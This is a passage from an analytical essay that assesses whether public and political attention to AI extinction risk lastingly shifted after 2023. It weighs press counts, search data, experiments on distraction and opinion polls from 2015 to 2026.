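A lasting result may not be the one campaigners wanted. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish waves of criticism, which can break up a policy monopoly, from waves of enthusiasm, which help build one. In 1955 Americans believed nuclear power would be too cheap to meter, and governments and private companies then spent billions of dollars on it. The public took two decades to become equally convinced that it was dangerous. In 2023 the public was both enthusiastic about AI and afraid of it, so the institutions that outlasted that mood might have been ones that mainly promoted the industry.

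### Four tests

This research suggests four questions to ask about a signal, meaning any event or figure that someone offers as evidence of a political shift.

Specificity is whether the signal concerned catastrophic risk or AI in general. Interest in one does not automatically carry over to the other. Schiff (2024), whose work Signé reports, compared public attention to AI on social media with attention to it in Congress. The public led policymakers on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on its ethics, even though policymakers were becoming more interested in ethics. Catastrophic risk is not quite the same subject as ethics, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that public worry about extinction will lead Congress to work on it.

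An action is better evidence of a lasting shift if whoever takes it gives something up. A senator who asks a worried question at a hearing loses nothing if the subject is forgotten a month later, but one who spends money on it or offends a rich industry probably expects the concern to last or holds it sincerely. MIRI gave something up when it changed its priorities, although this is evidence of what MIRI believed about politics, not of what politicians would do.

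A signal persisted if it stayed above its pre-2023 level after the news faded. Requiring it to stay at its peak would be too strict, because even a successful surge subsides. But staying above the earlier level is a fairly easy test to pass, since Downs expected attention to remain somewhat higher even for problems that society had given up trying to solve.

Entrenchment is how hard it would be for a successor to undo a commitment. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, while repealing a statute takes a majority in Congress and usually the president's agreement. An agency with staff and a budget falls between the two, depending on whether a law created it.

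The 1968 crime law passes all four tests, but the support for cap and trade in the 2008 presidential election does not. Both main candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, backed the policy, which limits total carbon emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. Their agreement seemed a very clear sign that the Overton window had shifted. McCain then turned against the bill that Democrats put forward in 2009, and cap and trade narrowly failed to become law in 2010. *The Challenges of Climate Change Policy* attributes the failure to competition from health care reform, growing public doubt about the science of global warming and the Democrats' loss of their mandate in Congress.

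| Test | Crime law of 1968 | Candidates' support for cap and trade in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Passes: it dealt with the problem that worried the public | Passes: both men supported a particular policy |
| Cost | Passes: federal spending doubled in real terms by 1972 | Fails: a campaign promise cost little |
| Persistence | Passes: spending kept rising after the surge of 1968 | Fails: the policy was off the agenda within about two years |
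| Entrenchment | Passes: only another act of Congress could repeal it | Fails: there was nothing to repeal |

Someone writing in 2023 could have applied all of these tests immediately except persistence, which would take time to observe. They could already see how specific a person's statement was, what that person had given up and, largely from the legal form, how entrenched a change was.

### How much five signals are worth

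Most people who claimed that the window had moved cited several kinds of evidence. Several kinds seem more convincing than one, but how much more depends on whether they are independent.

Suppose a surge of interest like the one in 2023 turns out to be durable one time in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. Now suppose five signals appear (say press coverage, a poll, a hearing, a speech and a summit), each twice as likely if the shift is durable as if it is a passing burst. By Bayes' rule, each independent signal doubles the odds, so five multiply them by 32, to 8 to 1. The probability that the shift is durable rises from 20% to 89%.

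But suppose that one event produced all five signals. The press covered it, the pollster asked about it, and the senator, the prime minister and the summit's organisers all responded to it. After the first signal, the other four would follow whether or not the shift was durable, so they are no further evidence that it was. The odds double once, to 1 to 2, and the probability is 33%. If the five signals come from two or three separate events, the probability lies in between.

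| Separate events behind the five signals | Odds that the shift is durable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Signals that share a cause can still be good evidence of a lasting shift if the shift itself is that cause, but they are weaker evidence if the cause would have produced the same signals during a passing burst of attention.

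The strength of the signals matters as well as their number. Press coverage rises in any burst of attention, so it may be only slightly more likely under a durable shift. If the probability of a durable shift starts at 20%, five independent signals that are each 1.2 times as likely under a durable shift as under a burst raise it to only 38%. A single signal that is ten times as likely, such as an expensive law aimed at catastrophic risk, would raise it to 71%. If a durable shift often produces a law and a burst rarely does, the absence of a law should lower the probability, but a list of encouraging events would leave that out.

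### ChatGPT or the open letters?

The 2023 signals were clearly not independent, since the same few events recur across the lists and many of the listed articles were about other items on the lists. People still disagree about whether the main cause was the technology or the people who warned about it.

In an online discussion about how people concerned with AI risk should try to influence institutions, one participant wrote that a large shift in the Overton window after ChatGPT had swept away the strategy of working quietly from inside in Washington. Another objected that this was a poor argument for speaking out, because the shift showed that people respond to seeing for themselves what AI can do, not that "a few brave people saying what they believe" can move them. The objector thought a shift caused by the pause letter or the CAIS statement would be better evidence for outspokenness,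 though even then policymakers might have learned from the signatures that many experts were worried. The objector liked the CAIS statement and believed it had a good amount of impact, but didn't know how much.

The order of events suggests that ChatGPT caused the general interest, since Wasil had compiled his list before the press reported the pause letter. But a popular chatbot doesn't by itself lead people to talk about human extinction. Many people who tried ChatGPT worried about cheating at school or losing their jobs. The letters and Hinton's warnings probably did much to direct some of the attention towards catastrophe, and the signals that pass the test of specificity are the most likely to have come from them.

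If that is right, the five signals in the example have perhaps two or three separate causes, and the illustrative probability is between 50% and 67% rather than 89%. It would be hard to be more exact. Even with complete figures for the 1960s, Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell whether press coverage, public concern or congressional hearings had started the surge of attention to crime, because each increased the others.

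How long the attention should last also depends on what caused it. If new AI systems caused it, as Barnett believed, each striking advance or accident should renew it without help from campaigners. If the letters caused it, continued attention would depend on whether the same people could keep attracting notice, and a second open letter is usually less newsworthy than the first.

### Levin and Wasil on the window as an image

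In 2024 Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin, argued that the window metaphor was misleading AI safety advocates. An extreme proposal could in principle narrow the Overton window, but Levin argued that the metaphor makes this hard to imagine, because people rarely close a real window by accident while trying to open it. People who rely on the metaphor would therefore underrate the risk that a radical demand makes its supporters, their allies and their other ideas look unreasonable.

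He thought the image also makes it easy to overlook the value of small gains. A minor reform can be hard to reverse, and it makes the next step look smaller. He had the impression that the more effective people in Washington look for such gains more often than they demand their ideal policy and then compromise. He said he knew of little systematic evidence for either approach, and asked for some.

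Wasil agreed with a lot of this but thought that thinking about the window made people worry too much about how radical a proposal was. He preferred to ask who the audience was and what it would find helpful. He had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers outside the AI safety world what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained that ideas were too radical. The nearest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why their idea couldn't happen, for example because it needed a particular committee's approval. In his experience, advocates did themselves more harm by being uninformed, explaining things badly or having no specific request. He thought the best-known attempts to move the window, including the pause letter, the CAIS statement and even Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, had done good.

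Levin replied that these were different kinds of act, since Yudkowsky's essay called for radical steps and the CAIS statement and Hinton's resignation, which he admired, did not. He said he regularly heard people in policy mention "bombing datacenters" as an example of an extreme idea, sometimes as a reason not to listen to anyone worried about AI. He also thought that radical proposals were harder to explain and usually needed more complicated procedures, so they were more likely to have the faults Wasil listed.

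Neither man had strong evidence. People asked in general terms about annoying meetings may not mention that they find a visitor's allies extreme, and policymakers who dismissed the subject entirely probably never agreed to meet. Levin relied on remarks he had overheard, and he admitted that some suggested the essay had made milder proposals look more reasonable. A third participant, who had worked in Washington for a long time, doubted that small gains were the way to succeed there. Congress now passes fewer bills, and those it passes tend to be very large.

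Levin's example of a small gain was the requirement in Biden's executive order that companies report on their most powerful models. He argued that it gave a government office the legal authority to collect this information, and that a later government could expand that office instead of creating one. Trump revoked the order before that could happen. Levin's general argument may still be sound, since officials keep what they learn even when a rule disappears, but the requirement was a poor example of a reform that is hard to reverse, because a president could cancel it with a signature.

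## What did media coverage and online searches show?

People who cited media coverage in 2023 mostly listed notable articles. Readers of *The Overton Window widens* added to Wasil's list. One reported that an *Atlantic* article mentioning existential risk was the ninth most popular on the magazine's website that day, and pointed to pieces on the front pages of the *New York Times* and *Economist* sites. MIRI had a traffic figure for Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*. Google search data were also available, but hardly anyone who said the window had moved used them.

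A list of articles can show that respectable outlets have published an argument, but it can't show a trend, because nobody knows how many articles the same outlets published on other subjects, or how many similar pieces the same search would have found in 2018. Popularity ranks can't show a trend either, since an article on AI could rank ninth on a website every week for years without readers becoming more interested.

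The apparent trend also depends on the denominator. Suppose a newspaper prints 10,000 articles a year. In the first year, 100 are about AI, and 10 of those are about extinction. In the second, 1,000 are about AI, and 50 of those are about extinction. Extinction's share of all articles has risen fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%, while its share of AI coverage has halved, from 10% to 5%. An advocate could honestly say that the press had opened up to the subject, and a critic that journalists writing about AI were more interested in other things.

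### Counts of articles

No one seems to have published a monthly count of articles on AI extinction risk covering 2022 to 2026, but several researchers have covered part of that period or a broader subject.

For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. These totals also lack a denominator, and an article can contain both terms without suggesting that AI might kill anyone. The dates are more useful. The numbers began to climb around 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the first British article appeared in 2007. The press gave the argument much more space in 2023, but British readers had already met it in stories about Hawking, Musk and Bostrom.

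*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. AI became more closely associated with danger after the launch, though "danger" can mean cheating in exams as well as extinction. The average number of mentions of AI per article rose from 8.8 to 11.8, which suggests that AI was more often the main subject. Some outlets had hardly covered AI before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample, and 3.5% of those from MSN, came from that earlier period.

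In Sweden, the increase from January 2023 was sharpest for articles about short-term risks, such as racially biased facial recognition, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). Articles about long-term risks increased less, and most articles made no central argument about risk.

The best estimate of extinction's share of the coverage comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected links to 1.2 million English-language online articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024, kept those from national news outlets whose political leaning was known, and were able to download 42,853. They then used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the articles that reported harms from AI and categorize the harms. Of the 16,312 articles it found, 7.24%, or about 1,180, mentioned existential risk, which included human extinction, loss of control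 and AI that acts against human interests. That was about four times as many as mentioned environmental damage, but far fewer than mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election disinformation (50.6%) or legal ones such as breaches of privacy (32.9%). Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%, a small gap considering how many people in 2023 expected the subject to become partisan.

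These figures are rough. Most of the articles were behind paywalls or had disappeared, so the sample probably under-represents newspapers such as the *New York Times*, which published several of the pieces on the 2023 lists. The researchers checked how GPT-4o had categorized 1,060 harms and judged 14.6% of its choices plainly wrong. The percentages also pool 34 months, so they can't show whether extinction's share rose in spring 2023 or fell afterwards.

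In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) counted how many of the 387,051 articles published by the *Wall Street Journal* from 2016 to 2025 contained at least one term for AI and one word for risk or uncertainty. Their share rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most steeply after 2022. The share was not falling by 2025, which suggests that interest in the dangers of AI was not just a fad of 2023.

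But Shen was studying share prices, and her count covers much more than catastrophic risk. An article counts even if its words for AI and for risk refer to separate subjects. She also used a computer to group the articles into topics, then matched the topics with a standard list of AI risks. No topic had any weight in the category for failures of AI safety. One headline in the sample reports that a "godfather of AI" was as concerned as ever about human extinction, so the *Journal* covered the subject, but apparently too rarely for it to stand out as a topic.

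Shen also found that most of the peaks in one of her series came from news about government and company policy, including the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. Some of the coverage was therefore a response to the same political events that people cited alongside it.

### What people searched for

Search data show the timing more clearly. In late 2023, a writer who worked in AI governance posted an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum of Google searches since January 2022. Search interest in existential risk from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023, between the release of GPT-4 and the CAIS statement, but had fallen back towards its earlier level by the time the analysis appeared. The writer remarked that if anyone had lost attention since the spring, it was the people warning about extinction.

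The decline in searches is the clearest evidence from 2023 that the surge was passing. When MIRI argued a few months later that the world had become more receptive, it did not mention this decline.

Searching takes little effort, however, and search data don't show why people searched. The figures can also change for reasons nobody can identify. In 2025, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June, stayed high for eight weeks, and dropped back to their earlier trend of steady growth on 2 August. Someone suggested that a European Commission consultation caused the increase, but that didn't explain why it ended so abruptly. Public curiosity rarely starts and stops on a particular day, so automated searches or a change in Google's methods seem at least as likely to be the cause.

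### Did extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics thought the coverage did damage, even if it was brief. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, described fear of extinction as a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies the harms of existing AI systems, said science fiction was distracting people from areas they could start working on immediately. An editorial in *Nature* that month told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

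Few of the critics explained how the distraction would work. Blake Richards and three colleagues did, arguing in *Noema* that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. They were mainly worried about losing attention for climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Others suspected a motive behind talk of AI destroying humanity, which *Nature* said suited the technology companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* later contrasted AI companies with the tobacco industry, which had held off regulation by calling for more research.

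According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly argues that stories of superintelligence distract the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

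The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum tested the claim with the search data, using a causal model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each present harm, and interest in existential risk may also affect interest in the harm. If nothing else affects both, any association that remains after controlling for general interest in AI is the effect of interest in existential risk on interest in the harm. The table gives some of the estimates. The middle column shows the change in searches for a topic when interest in existential risk rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation. The last column compares the period after the spring surge with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge.

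| Search topic | Estimated effect, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Change in interest after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to 0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59) | −0.1 |
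| Meredith Whittaker | +0.1 (−0.06 to 0.35) | +0.6 |

For ten of the 14 topics, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the other four, two were positive and two were negative. The writer named only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, and noted that people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. The interval for AI ethics is also just below zero, which is slight evidence of distraction there too.

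The writer admitted that the model was not accurate, because other influences probably affect both kinds of interest, and called the evidence weak. A check in the same analysis gives further reason for doubt. Interest in existential risk should increase searches for people who warn about it, such as Stuart Russell and Yudkowsky, but their estimates were 0.3 and 0.1, while the estimate for Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of such warnings, was 0.4. The argument may have brought the critics as much publicity as the people they were criticising, or the estimates may reflect the effect of general AI news rather than existential risk.

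The rise in searches for present harms after the spring is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the two subjects don't compete for attention, but interest in existential risk had fallen by then, so any competition would have been weaker.

The other evidence in the analysis concerned institutions. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $0.57 million over five years. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The writer conceded that foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of this money may reflect priorities from before the surge. The writer also sympathized more with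 the people worried about extinction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines, while everyone else read five, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

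The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses. A p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a reliable result.

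| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
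| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people, these effects should be negative. The only negative effect is on the rating of impact in the second experiment. It falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only reliable effect is an increase. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

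The result is strong evidence against the idea that a reader who starts to fear extinction stops caring about bias or job losses. But participants could give high ratings to both, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants also rated AI just after reading a few headlines. This was a year after the main wave of coverage, so many in the control group had probably already seen similar stories.

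The figures from Allaham and colleagues are more direct evidence about the press. If existential risk appeared in only 7% of articles on AI's harms, it can't have displaced much coverage of other harms. The critics' case is stronger for a few weeks in the spring of 2023, or for a particular summit agenda, than for the whole period.

The forum analyst came to think that the argument about distraction was unimportant. People who consider extinction a fantasy will object to any attention it gets, while people who think it fairly likely will accept other harms getting somewhat less attention. Evidence about headlines and searches is unlikely to settle that disagreement.

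### After the surge

Press coverage is weak evidence partly because an outlet gives up little by printing an alarming story and may gain readers, as *TIME* did. Coverage is also not entrenched, since an editor can drop the subject the next day. The articles about the open letters and the searches for existential risk were specifically about catastrophe, but only a small part of the larger counts was. The measures differ most in persistence. General coverage of AI and risk kept growing in the *Wall Street Journal*, while searches for existential risk fell within months.

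The coverage might still have produced reporters who knew the subject, but the published studies count articles rather than staff, so they can't show whether it did. Some outlets that had barely covered AI before ChatGPT began to do so, but the quality of the older coverage was not encouraging. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a study of the British press in 2018, which found that nearly 60% of articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A press with those habits would readily report a warning signed by the heads of AI companies, but might not pursue the subject once the warnings stopped.

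There is better evidence that journalists came to treat the argument as respectable. Nerlich recalls that when Cambridge University set up a centre for the study of existential risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for "Terminator studies". In 2023 Will Douglas Heaven, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop, wrote that an extreme view had become a "mainstream talking point". A week after the CAIS statement, the *Columbia Journalism Review* introduced Laws's interview with the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by suggesting that journalists might have to get used to covering AI as an existential question. This change could outlast a fall in the number of articles, because a reporter who returned to the subject later would not have to start by defending it.

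Observers disagree about what happened to attention to AI risk over the next few years. *Humanity in the Age of AI* describes a "dramatic resurgence" of claims about existential risk in 2025, citing the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A month earlier, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had written in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns centred on existential risk had "not produced sustained mobilization". By March 2026 the subject seemed quiet enough for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy to interview Soares on a podcast called *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). All three accounts could be right, since a new book can restart an argument among people who follow AI without reaching many others.

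Attention was high again six months later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that his post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million. A post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, had about one million in its first 48 hours.

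Lichtenberg concluded that the Overton window was "more open than ever". He thought the audience had changed more than the argument. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023, but by September 2026 most Americans opposed having one nearby, and many worried about their electricity bills. If he was right, part of Coxon's audience was responding to a grievance that has little to do with extinction. Lichtenberg also raised the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible just because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, but it makes view counts a poor guide to how many people have been persuaded.

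The view counts suggest that attention to extinction in late 2026 was well above its 2024 level, though counts for single posts are no substitute for a series of articles, and Sharma's count covers only two days. Attention was also unsteady, since Sharma gave much the same warning seven months before Coxon and reached a far smaller audience.

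## What did the opinion polls show?

Unlike lists of articles, opinion polls can test for political change, because pollsters can put the same question to a new sample years later. Wasil, Tegmark and the plan *Taking control* all cited polls in 2023. By September there had been about 28 high-quality American surveys on AI that year, according to *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a short review by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Most Americans in these surveys were uneasy about AI and wanted the government to regulate it. Few of the surveys can show whether people had come to these views only in 2023.

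### The polls people cited

The Monmouth University Poll (2023) interviewed people by telephone about six weeks before GPT-4 came out. YouGov (2023), a commercial pollster, asked about extinction on 3 April, five days after the press first reported the pause letter. The following week it ran a more careful version that took account of comments on the first. Rethink Priorities (2023), a non-profit think tank, polled Americans in April and again just after the CAIS statement. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2023) reports the second set of results.

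| Poll | Interviews in 2023 | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | 26–30 January | 805 adults | 55% very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race |
| YouGov | 3 April | 20,810 adults | 46% very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race; 69% for a six-month pause |
| YouGov | 7–11 April | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% concerned, as before; 57–61% for a pause, depending on the wording |
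| Rethink Priorities | April | 2,444 adults | 51% for a pause; 9% thought extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely |
| Jamie E and David_Moss | 2–3 June | 2,407 adults | 59% agreed with the CAIS statement, 26% disagreed |

In an August poll that YouGov conducted for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of respondents wanted to slow AI down. The institute campaigns for caution about AI, as AI Impacts warned its readers.

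Two strategists misreported the Monmouth figure. *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), published the day after the poll's release, reported that 55% of Americans thought AI could eventually pose an existential threat, and Wasil repeated this in March. Monmouth had asked people how worried they were about such a threat. The 55% combined the 25% who were very worried with the 30% who were somewhat worried. People can be somewhat worried about something they consider very unlikely, such as a plane crash. Stein-Perlman concluded that making people care enough to act was not the main challenge, though he added that public support was far from sufficient for a good government response.

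In 2015, 44% were worried. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 11-point rise, but it could have happened at any time in almost eight years, and it came before the open letters and Hinton's departure from Google. People who had heard a lot about recent AI developments were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing.

Answers to Monmouth's other repeated questions hardly changed. In 2023, 41% expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with 42% in 2015 and 39% in 1987, when another firm asked the same question. Pessimism about AI was therefore about as common before most Americans had used the internet as it was after ChatGPT's release, although optimism fell from 20% to 9% between 1987 and 2023.

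Support for regulation also predated 2023. Stein-Perlman cited a 2017 poll in which 71% of Americans wanted national rules for AI, and Rethink Priorities mentioned one from November 2022 in which 82% thought the government should regulate it. Most voters would already have agreed with a politician who called for AI regulation in 2022, so a similar majority in 2023 is poor evidence that the window had moved.

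Tegmark made the more precise claim that the polls had changed after the pause letter. But he had no earlier figure for comparison, because pollsters had little reason to ask about a six-month pause before the letter proposed one. The figures from the weeks after the letter suggest that support for a pause fell slightly.

### How much the wording mattered

On 3 April, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and then asked whether they supported one. The question included no opposing view, so some of the 69% who supported a pause might have been deferring to the experts. In the retest, YouGov randomly gave each person one of three versions. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% with the original wording, and 60% when YouGov added that critics thought the letter overstated the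 risks and threatened valuable research. Only about 330 people saw each version, so each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

The difference between the two polls was larger. The original wording got 69% on 3 April and 61% about a week later. Slight differences in the samples and question order may explain some of this drop. YouGov also noted that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, and an eight-point drop is roughly what one would expect if some people had been reacting to the news.

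Rethink Priorities found less support for a pause, with 51% in favor and 25% opposed. Its question referred only to "some" technology leaders and included the views of others who disagreed. It also offered a neutral option, which 20% chose. Supporters still outnumbered opponents two to one, so the balance of opinion did not depend on YouGov's wording.

Other answers changed much more from one poll to the next. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and got 48%. Both pollsters also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In Monmouth's poll 55% were in favour and 41% against, while Rethink Priorities estimated 70% and 21%. The polls differed in their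 methods as well as their wording, so it is hard to know which caused the gaps in the results.

Whether a majority wants to slow AI down can also depend on the options a poll offers. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 72% wanted to slow down and 12% wanted to go faster. A poll by the research company Public First also let people say that development should continue at about the same pace. That was the most common answer, at 39%, while 33% wanted to slow down.

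Estimates of the chance of extinction varied the most. In June, Jamie E and David_Moss asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of Americans would have answered zero. The median was 15%, and a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 26%, so the same survey could support a headline of 1% or 26%. Another survey found a median of 1%. AI Impacts argued that people's real estimates, if they had any, must be well below 15%, because people considered several other dangers greater.

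Few people had ever needed to estimate how likely the world was to end, and Rethink Priorities worried that some of its respondents were giving "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot when asked. A few answers in other surveys suggest that this was a real problem. When three pollsters asked whether AI was already smarter than humans, between 6% and 22% agreed, though some may have thought the question was about intelligence in the abstract. People can more easily hold a consistent view on whether companies should be more careful, and the polls agree much more closely on that question.

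### AI compared with other dangers

In its retest, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. Nuclear weapons and a world war ranked highest, at two-thirds each, followed by pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). An act of God, an asteroid and a worldwide inability to have children ranked below AI, and an alien invasion came last at 25%.

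That last figure gives some idea of how much concern a pollster can produce just by naming a danger. One in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine. Earlier in the same poll, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and only 43% were concerned, fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. This is inconsistent, because extinction by AI is one kind of extinction, but a specific danger is easier to imagine than a general one.

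Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction. An estimated 42% of Americans would choose nuclear war and only 4% would choose AI, fewer than would choose an asteroid impact. So the 59% who agreed with the CAIS statement in June did not necessarily think AI was as dangerous as nuclear war, although the statement names the two together. They may have read it as saying only that AI deserves some attention too.

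To test whether people were hiding their fears, the April poll also had respondents guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been reluctant to admit their fears, or may have overestimated how worried others were. Either way, there was no sign of a large hidden majority that a campaign could encourage to speak up.

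### Did people think about it?

Salience is how much people think about an issue and how they rank it against others. A voter can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity and then never consider it when choosing a candidate. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that in their daily lives, 72% of Americans worried only a little or not at all about AI's effects. The figure was still 68% in early June, after Hinton had left Google and the CAIS statement had made headlines around the world. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no overall change.

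Gallup uses a stricter measure, asking Americans every month to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words. In 2023 fewer than 1% named AI. By 2026, AI still had no category of its own in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The closest was "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% named in April, August and September. It was below 0.5% in every other month from January to July, including in July's telephone poll of 1,200 adults (Gallup, 2026). In September 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Concern about AI may explain a few of the other answers, such as unemployment, but only 1% named that.

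The August interviews came after the Hugging Face hack, which Leong thought had greatly widened the Overton window. Even then, hardly anyone called technology the country's most important problem. When Gallup asked about voters' priorities for the midterm elections, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Elmore's observation that Americans now ranked AI danger above abortion and guns may therefore mean less than it seems to. In Gallup's September figures, abortion was at 1% and guns were below 0.5%, so an issue could rank above both and still be near the bottom of the list. However, Gallup's question doesn't measure how much people care about problems they rank lower. Some voters care a great deal about abortion even if they consider another problem more important, so politicians still fight elections over it.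 A low score shows that AI was not a leading worry for the whole country, but it doesn't show that politicians could safely ignore it.

### Did the concern last?

A few pollsters have repeated the same question often enough to show a trend. The table includes Monmouth's figures because they provide an early baseline.

| Share of Americans | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
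| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and Park) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46% (April), 43% (November) | – | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |
| Worried about AI's threat to human existence (Monmouth University Poll) | 44% (2015) | 55% | – | – | – |

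The best evidence of a lasting change comes from Pew Research Center figures in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has since stayed within two points of its 2023 level, which is not what one would expect from Downs's cycle.

The average held steady, but concern moved in opposite directions in two age groups. Among people aged 50 to 64, it peaked at 59% in 2023 and had fallen to 47% by June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 42% to 55% over the same period. Many of the people who became alarmed in 2023 seem to have calmed down since. Pew also asked about AI in daily life, and jobs are an obvious reason for younger adults to worry. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to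 73% in 2026.

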